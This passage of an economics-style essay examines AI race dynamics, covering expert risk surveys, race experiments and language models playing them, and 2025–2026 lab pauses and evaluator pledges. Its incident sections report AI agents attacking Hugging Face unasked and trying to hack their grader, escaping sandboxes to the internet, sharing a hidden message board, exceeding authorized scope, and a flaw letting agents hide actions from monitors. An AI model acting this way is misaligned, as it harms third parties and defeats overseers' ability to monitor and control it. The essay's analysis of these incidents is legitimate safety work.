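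Only about 10 percent of the nearly 20,000 invited researchers replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions assumed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' concern. It may also understate it, because the sample came from people who had published at major conferences and in one journal, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the frontier companies publish there less and less.

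Some of those researchers are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But one person's estimate says little about the company as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people matters. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50 percent before it began, in answer to a question adapted from the one that gave 5 percent among researchers in 2023. (The wording was slightly different, and more than two years had passed.)

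*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is, because someone who thought the chance was 3 percent could reasonably want to slow down, as could someone worried mainly about jobs.

The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are both below the 11.8 percent that Gan's model requires, but they also cover futures in which takeoff is slow, well regulated or never happens. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a full-speed takeoff and that nearly all the danger comes from that scenario. An overall estimate of 10 percent then means a 20 percent risk if the takeoff happens. At 20 percent the model fits, and removing the contest first closes 58 percent of the gap instead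 of 91 percent. This is a reasonable argument for using a number above the survey median, but it doesn't justify one near 75 percent unless the researcher also thinks a full-speed takeoff is unlikely.

### The Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to get more careful answers from 272 experts by using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments took no new measures.

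The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The estimate for competition between developers or states was 16.6 percent, which suggests that many experts take seriously the competition that the race models describe. With practical safety measures in place, the estimates were still above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

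However, a catastrophe in this study is an event that causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could do that much financial damage and leave every AI lab in business, so most such events would not end the race in Gan's model. The 24 risks also overlap. One AI-designed weapon could count as a dangerous capability, a weapons risk and a result of competition, so it makes no sense to add the figures up or combine them as if the risks were independent. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, treating them as independent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one.

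The study's 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This range shows only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is a better source for which risks experts worry about most than for the hazard rate in an economic model.

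Some critics would stop using such numbers altogether. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise probabilities. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticizing environmental predictions of doom and claim no special expertise in AI. Their advice is sensible, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run still has to judge how likely those paths are, even without writing down a number.

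### Harms nobody has foreseen

The worst dangers may also be ones nobody has identified. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

Suppose AI accidents of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $1 billion each. An analyst who looks only at the past expects losses of $2 billion a year. Then someone describes a way for AI agents to bring down the power grid, and experts estimate that it has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. That adds $5 billion to the expected yearly loss. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster that nobody has thought of, the estimate is still $10 billion too low.

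To find more of these missing disasters, Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation". One team writes detailed stories of how things could go wrong, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The two groups repeat the process but stay independent, so that the people who invent a story don't also decide how plausible it is. The process can lower estimates as well as raise them, since a frightening scenario may turn out to need many unlikely steps.

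Insurers already estimate what specific terrorist attacks would cost them. In 2024 a US government program asked them to do this for a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind direction. The Belfer Center study that Casper co-wrote does something similar for AI by working through a hypothetical terrorist attack. It covers attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

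In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to assume that the bomb had gone off and estimate only the damage, which they could work out from the buildings and businesses they insured nearby. The race models instead assume that a catastrophe destroys everything the labs have, and they need an estimate of its probability. Underwriters have no claims history from which to estimate that, so their figures for the largest disasters would still be opinions. However, opinions about a specific chain of events are easier to question than a single number like 75 percent. The method should work better for smaller disasters that insurers could survive and pay for.

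## Laboratory experiments and simulated populations

Experiments can show how people behave in a race when they know the odds, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid online participants to act as rival companies. The results support the title's claim less well than one might expect.

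### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them at random. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step forward, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

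Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance.

The table shows a player's expected points when both players stick to one choice throughout. The last column shows how often the 338 players in the main analysis made the unsafe choice from the second round on.

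| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

If these were the only two strategies, being unsafe would always be more profitable at 10 percent, and the other two rows would be coordination games like the one in the first section. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent makes unsafe play much less profitable, so Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that it would reduce unsafe play. They found no difference. They also expected people's choices among gambles in a separate task to help predict how often those people were unsafe, but the choices did not.

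Players were unsafe more often at 10 percent, but this is weak evidence that risk matters. Fernández Domingos and Han added that treatment later, after seeing how people played, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics. (One caption in the paper describes the difference the wrong way round.)

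### Copying the rival, and falling behind

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In one regression, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. A player who chose the unsafe option half the time after a rival's safe move would therefore choose it about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe move.

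Because players were paired at random, cautious players were no more likely than others to meet cautious players, so at least some of this effect is probably a real response to the rival. Its size is less certain, because the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe overall than others, gives a much smaller effect that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

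The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. In that example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no change to 64 percent. The effect isn't significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. It also seems to reverse after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were further ahead were more likely to make another unsafe choice.

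In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a follower races to catch up while the leader may slow down. The experiment offers only slight evidence that people play this way, but better evidence that they respond to what a rival does.

### A disaster that hits everyone

An unsafe player in this race endangered nobody else. Economists and biologists have studied shared disasters mainly with climate change in mind. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent.

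| Chance of losing everything after missing the target | Left per student if all pay equally and reach it | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students in the last row were right not to pay, because reaching the target cost more than the loss they could expect from missing it. In the first row, paying was clearly better for everyone, but half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. Each student could hope that the others would make up the difference. With only ten groups, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent, but groups did not reliably cooperate even when the danger was obvious.

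In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Players inclined to cooperate kept cooperating even when their group had fallen short, but those determined to free ride didn't change. Public statements by lab leaders might therefore reassure rivals who already want to slow down, but not persuade the others.

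### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The students in Milinski's experiment knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared a known threshold with an uncertain one. Groups of ten had to contribute enough chips to avoid a disaster that would cost each player €15. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each.

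Suppose first that the group needs exactly 150 chips. If everyone contributes 15, each player pays €6. A player who holds back even one chip causes the disaster, saving at most €6 and losing €15, so contributing 15 each is an equilibrium. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because nobody can reach 150 alone. This is a coordination game, in which the players need only trust each other to contribute.

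Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Once the group has contributed 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes the chip and €1.50 to the group. But the group has only 100 cheap chips, and the rest cost €1 each. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to contribute everything but each player would rather keep the expensive chips.

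Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved much as this theory predicts. Groups usually avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports the same pattern across several experiments, and says catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when the threshold is uncertain. People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

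This is bad news for pacing, because both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how far they can safely go, but nobody knows that about AI. Research could still help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds, even without finding the exact one. In the chip game, if the possible thresholds spanned no more than 15 chips, giving up an expensive chip would be worth at least €1 to the player who did so, and full cooperation would again be an equilibrium. With a slightly wider range it would not be, so modest improvements in the science could achieve nothing for a long time and then suddenly matter a great deal. Agreeing on a limit that everyone can see might also help, even if nobody knows whether it is in quite the right place.

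### From volunteers to companies

These results don't show how often an AI company would take a dangerous shortcut. The prize in the race experiment was £2, and players who suffered a setback still kept a £2 participation fee, so their choices are a poor guide to how people would treat a risk to their own lives. Random clicking would have produced unsafe choices half the time, which is close to the observed 56 percent. However, players had to pass a comprehension test, and their reactions to each other suggest that many were paying attention.

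The volunteers and students also decided alone, over a few minutes. A company's lawyers and employees can object or leave, and the company may deal with the same rivals for years. These pressures could make a company more or less careful than a volunteer.

The biggest problem is that the experimenters chose the payoffs. Players in the race game knew that unsafe work was 50 percent faster, that the winner got a large bonus, and exactly how likely a setback was. Their behavior can't show whether any of that is true of AI. The race also had no shared disaster, and the climate games had no prize for getting ahead, so none of these experiments tests the hazard externality and the contest together.

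These experiments are more useful for challenging theories than for making forecasts. If volunteers who have read the exact risk on their screens don't become more careful when it rises from 60 to 90 percent, a model in which labs adjust precisely to small changes in the hazard rate needs some other justification. Labs have much more expertise and much more at stake, which might be justification enough, but nobody has tested whether these differences make labs respond more precisely.

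### Strategies that spread by imitation

Some models assume much less calculation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's last move. A developer sometimes compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

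1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff)).

The number β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0.1, a developer has an 88 percent chance of copying someone who earns 20 more and a 12 percent chance of copying someone who earns 20 less. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Successful strategies spread even though no developer plans ahead.

Suppose the race is short and nearly all the value is in the final prize. Unsafe developers work s times as fast and lose everything with probability p. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but sooner, so per unit of time each expects (1 − p) × s/2. Both do better by being safe when

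p > 1 − 1/s.

For safety to spread, however, it has to do better in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)s against a safe rival and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one. Safety comes out ahead when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent:

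| Chance of a setback | What spreads | What is better for developers | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Makes developers worse off |
| 33–78% | Unsafe development | Safe development | Makes developers better off |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | None |

Conditional safety doesn't help much in a short race, because a developer that starts out safe falls behind in the first round and never catches up. More competitors make things worse, since a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. With five developers, the same calculation gives an upper boundary of about 94 percent, up from 78.

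Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can do harm. If the chance of a setback is 20 percent, two unsafe developers each get 1.2 times as much per unit of time as two safe ones, so a rule that forced everyone to be safe would reduce their payoff by a sixth. But this calculation counts only the developers' payoffs. If a setback did ten times as much harm to the public as to the developer, safety would be better at any risk above 3 percent, and most of the zone where regulation does harm would disappear. Han and colleagues also consider disasters whose harm the developers share, but that still leaves out everyone outside the race.

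In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize. In Han and colleagues' example, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival, after paying 1 for safety. Two unsafe developers each earn 2, or 1.8 after allowing for a 10 percent risk. If monitors catch unsafe work 70 percent of the time and cancel the developer's income for that round, safe strategies take over and everyone earns 1 instead of 1.8. The developers are poorer because safety costs each of them half their income and prevents only a small loss to them. The sanction would still be worthwhile if it prevented large losses to outsiders.

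It is also hard to match human behavior with imitation models. Fernández Domingos and Han built one for their experiment, adding a strategy that starts out unsafe and then copies the rival. When imitation is strong, the model predicts that nearly everyone is unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent and hardly anyone at 90, whereas real players were unsafe equally often at both. The model fits the data best when imitation is very weak (β = 0.01) and developers often switch at random. At that β, a developer copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time. With this much randomness, the model will predict moderate amounts of unsafe play almost whatever the payoffs are, so the fit provides little evidence about why people were unsafe.

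### Language models as players

AI systems can also play these games, much more cheaply than people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Han, had seven language models play the £2 race with no money at stake. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

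OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54 percent, but similar averages can result from different behavior. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the games by how they unfolded and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The models also differed from one another in how they responded to risk.

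It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The check didn't include the seven models, which may well do better.

The models' choices also depend heavily on how the prompt describes their role. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it acted unsafely 6 percent of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63 percent if it described one who liked risk, even though the rules and payoffs were the same. A simulated race between labs could come out safe or dangerous largely because of how someone wrote the prompt. For now, language models are more useful for finding flaws in an experiment before researchers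 pay people to take part than for predicting what a company would do.

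## What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have recently faced real versions of these choices, with billions of dollars at stake. Their behavior is more relevant than behavior in a £2 race. But there are few companies, the facts are mostly self-reported and there is no comparison group, so an episode can at best fit one prediction better than another.

### How long a lead lasts

In most of the race models, labs give up safety because being ahead is worth a lot. So far, most leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

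A company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models, because it may release the next leading model itself. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which score about 156, 158 and 161 on the index. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same months, score between 155 and 156.5. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty (GPT-5.4 Pro's interval runs from 155 to 165), so some of the 17 changes may be noise.

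Companies further back are also close to the frontier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

A former governor of India's central bank writes in Mint that many in the industry believe the first lab with a fully self-improving model will take a permanent lead. He expects other labs to catch up within a month or two, partly because labs can hire each other's workers. If Gan's assumption about how much speed helps is right, a seven-week lead raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 36 percent.

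But the record comes from a period when people still did most of the research, so it can't refute predictions about what happens once AI does most of it. It also covers only models the companies chose to release. Short leads are not reassuring in themselves, because *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that labs will cut the most corners when the race is close.

### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build bigger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

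This closely resembles the rule in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams that know one another's capabilities, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. It is probably the clearest case of a company stating in writing that competition limits its restraint. Anthropic's motive is less clear. It may have wanted to protect its business, or it may have thought that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, as in Tan's model with a more dangerous rival. It may also have found the old promise unworkable for reasons unrelated to competition, although that wouldn't explain why the new one mentions a lead.

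OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability, until strong safeguards were in place. In an August 2026 letter, reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Senator Bernie Sanders accused all three companies of betraying their commitments. By then OpenAI had invoked the critical threshold for its new model, Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but was not interested in an extended pause.

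Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on whether those safeguards were strong enough, and the company made that judgment itself. All these promises share this weakness. Rivals can't learn much from them about whether a lab will really stop, because the lab can declare the condition satisfied.

### Whether restraint spreads

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm slows down because it expects its rival to match its speed. In July 2026 employees of the leading labs signed an open letter with a more modest request, for the ability to slow development later if necessary. The debate that followed was about whether the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argued that they weren't, because the danger was so great and one lab's stopping would make it easier for others to stop. Samuel Hammond, a policy commentator, wrote that the companies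 felt locked into one.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about the pace and said OpenAI would also adopt such evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but also said that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to a launch Meta had delayed on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

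So one lab's pledge drew a matching pledge from its main rival almost immediately. But the pledge was about access, and letting evaluators in costs a lab much less ground than slowing down. Keeping it took longer:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 12 September | 12 September |
| First embedded evaluators announced under the pledge, apart from Accenture | 15 October (33 days) | 16 November (65 days) |
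| Who | METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

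OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are narrower than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another safety group says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them.

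According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI told reporters that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The commitment set no deadline, so OpenAI could still meet it, but it had not done so as of November.

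The gap became more worrying in October, when OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if other employees believe the two, evaluators will learn less, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

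Anthropic's move probably affected at least the timing and wording of Altman's pledge, which he made in direct reply to Amodei more than two weeks before the White House accord. OpenAI might still have brought in evaluators without Anthropic's example. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI also links its program to the accord, which asked for independent evaluators.

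Labs may also copy each other's safety practices to attract staff. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Unlike in the race models, a lab here gains by being visibly careful. This should work best for practices that recruits can see and that don't slow the lab down much.

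On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed its next model. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Their proposal concerns where AI development should stop, not how fast it should go, so it isn't equivalent to Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those models were trained and released before Anthropic's essay, so they are weak evidence of how Google will respond.

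### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

In Tan's model, an accident short of catastrophe won't slow developers unless governments change the payoffs. The July break-in at Hugging Face was such an accident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

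Several slowdowns followed:

- In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that part of its training stopped for two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
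- On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

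No law required any of this, so a strict reading of Tan's prediction looks wrong. The pauses better fit the amended version, in which a company also learns from an accident that its own systems are less safe than it thought, or suffers losses that it alone bears. OpenAI had reason to expect such losses. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, citing 80 incidents. The lawsuit came too late to explain the pauses, but fear of being sued might help explain them.

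The 11-day pause also looks more like a repair than an attempt to slow the race. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and carried on. A company with no interest in slowing the race would still want to contain its agents. Shelving a finished model costs more, so it is better evidence of restraint. But customers also don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had other models to sell.

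It is even harder to tell whether one company's accident slowed another. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a rival's public failure can make a firm hold back its own release. Amodei also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organizations during tests, so the company had reasons to slow down regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

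### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the closest thing to voluntary pacing so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model to help improve later ones for the first 14 days after training, except in safety and security research. Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January.

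Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay, which makes it a better test of pacing than OpenAI's repairs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that in June Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, which is what a firm in a coordination game would offer. This time Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

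Tech Trenches is skeptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Even so, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

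The delay may also have been self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can give up some ground and still be ahead, and rules that slow everyone might protect its position. The delay is therefore consistent with the February policy, under which a large enough lead makes a pause possible. A leader that takes the danger seriously would also delay under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. One delay isn't enough to tell these motives apart, and a second delay after Anthropic had fallen behind would be better evidence.

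The delay's direct effect on safety is probably small. In Gan's calibrated model, if one of three labs finishes six weeks late and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 74 percent. The calculation assumes the lab finishes the full six weeks late, but Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued, so its actual delay may be shorter. Anthropic also moved staff to safety work, which could matter more than the delay.

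### What outsiders find out, and when

Pacing also depends on how long a lab can move ahead without rivals noticing. The companies have been slow to disclose some events and quick with others:

| Event | When it happened | When the public heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
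| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to 5 days |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

The first row comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the second, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew what had happened. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. According to Mowshowitz, models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack.

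These delays don't prove that companies were hiding anything, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. But failing to notice is also a problem for the theory, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm knows what its own systems can do and only its rival doesn't. A lab that doesn't know its agents are communicating can't reliably pace itself, even if it wants to.

The last row differs because OpenAI knew on 1 October that it had restarted, while its rivals could have believed for three more weeks that it was still paused. For a lab deciding whether to match a rival's pause, learning that the pause has ended matters as much as learning that it has begun.

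Companies can keep a capability out of public use for longer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a four-month lag is well within the limit that still allows pacing if the hazard rate is 0.15 a year, but too long if it is 0.13. Rivals could learn about Mythos before its general release, though, because METR added an early version to its public chart in May. Keeping a model from customers while telling rivals about it is probably safer, because the lab gets time to study the model without surprising rivals later.

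Tests just before release can't shorten these lags much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. On 22 October, two outside groups with earlier access, METR and Redwood Research, reported several important new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

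## Liability, insurance, taxes and compute prices

Fear of lawsuits may help explain why OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into other companies. Governments could strengthen that motive by making developers pay for the danger they create, through taxes and insurance premiums before an accident or damages after one.

### Charging for expected harm

Let v(s) be the value of speed s to a developer, after subtracting its own expected losses, and let h(s) be the expected harm to everyone else. Left alone, the developer speeds up until going faster adds nothing to v. The best speed for society is lower, where

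gain to the developer from one more unit of speed = expected harm to others from that unit.

A developer that has to pay h(s) keeps v(s) − h(s), which is also society's net gain, so the speed that is best for the developer is also best for society. The government doesn't need to know what slowing down would cost the developer. The developer already knows this and takes it into account, as Kaplow and Shavell (2002) point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. But the government does need to know the harm, which is usually hard to measure, as Baumol and Oates (1971) warned in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*.

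Suppose a developer can skip up to six months of testing, and each month it skips is worth $60 million to it. An accident would do $10 billion of harm to others. Each skipped month adds more danger than the one before:

| Month skipped | Added chance of an accident | Added harm to others | Added liability, firm with $6 billion | Added liability, firm with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% | $10 million | $6 million | $2 million |
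| 2nd | 0.3% | $30 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| 3rd | 0.5% | $50 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| 4th | 0.7% | $70 million | $42 million | $14 million |
| 5th | 0.9% | $90 million | $54 million | $18 million |
| 6th | 1.1% | $110 million | $66 million | $22 million |

Without a charge, the developer skips all six months, and the expected harm of $360 million offsets the whole gain. If it has to pay the amounts in the third column in advance, it skips three months and pays $90 million.

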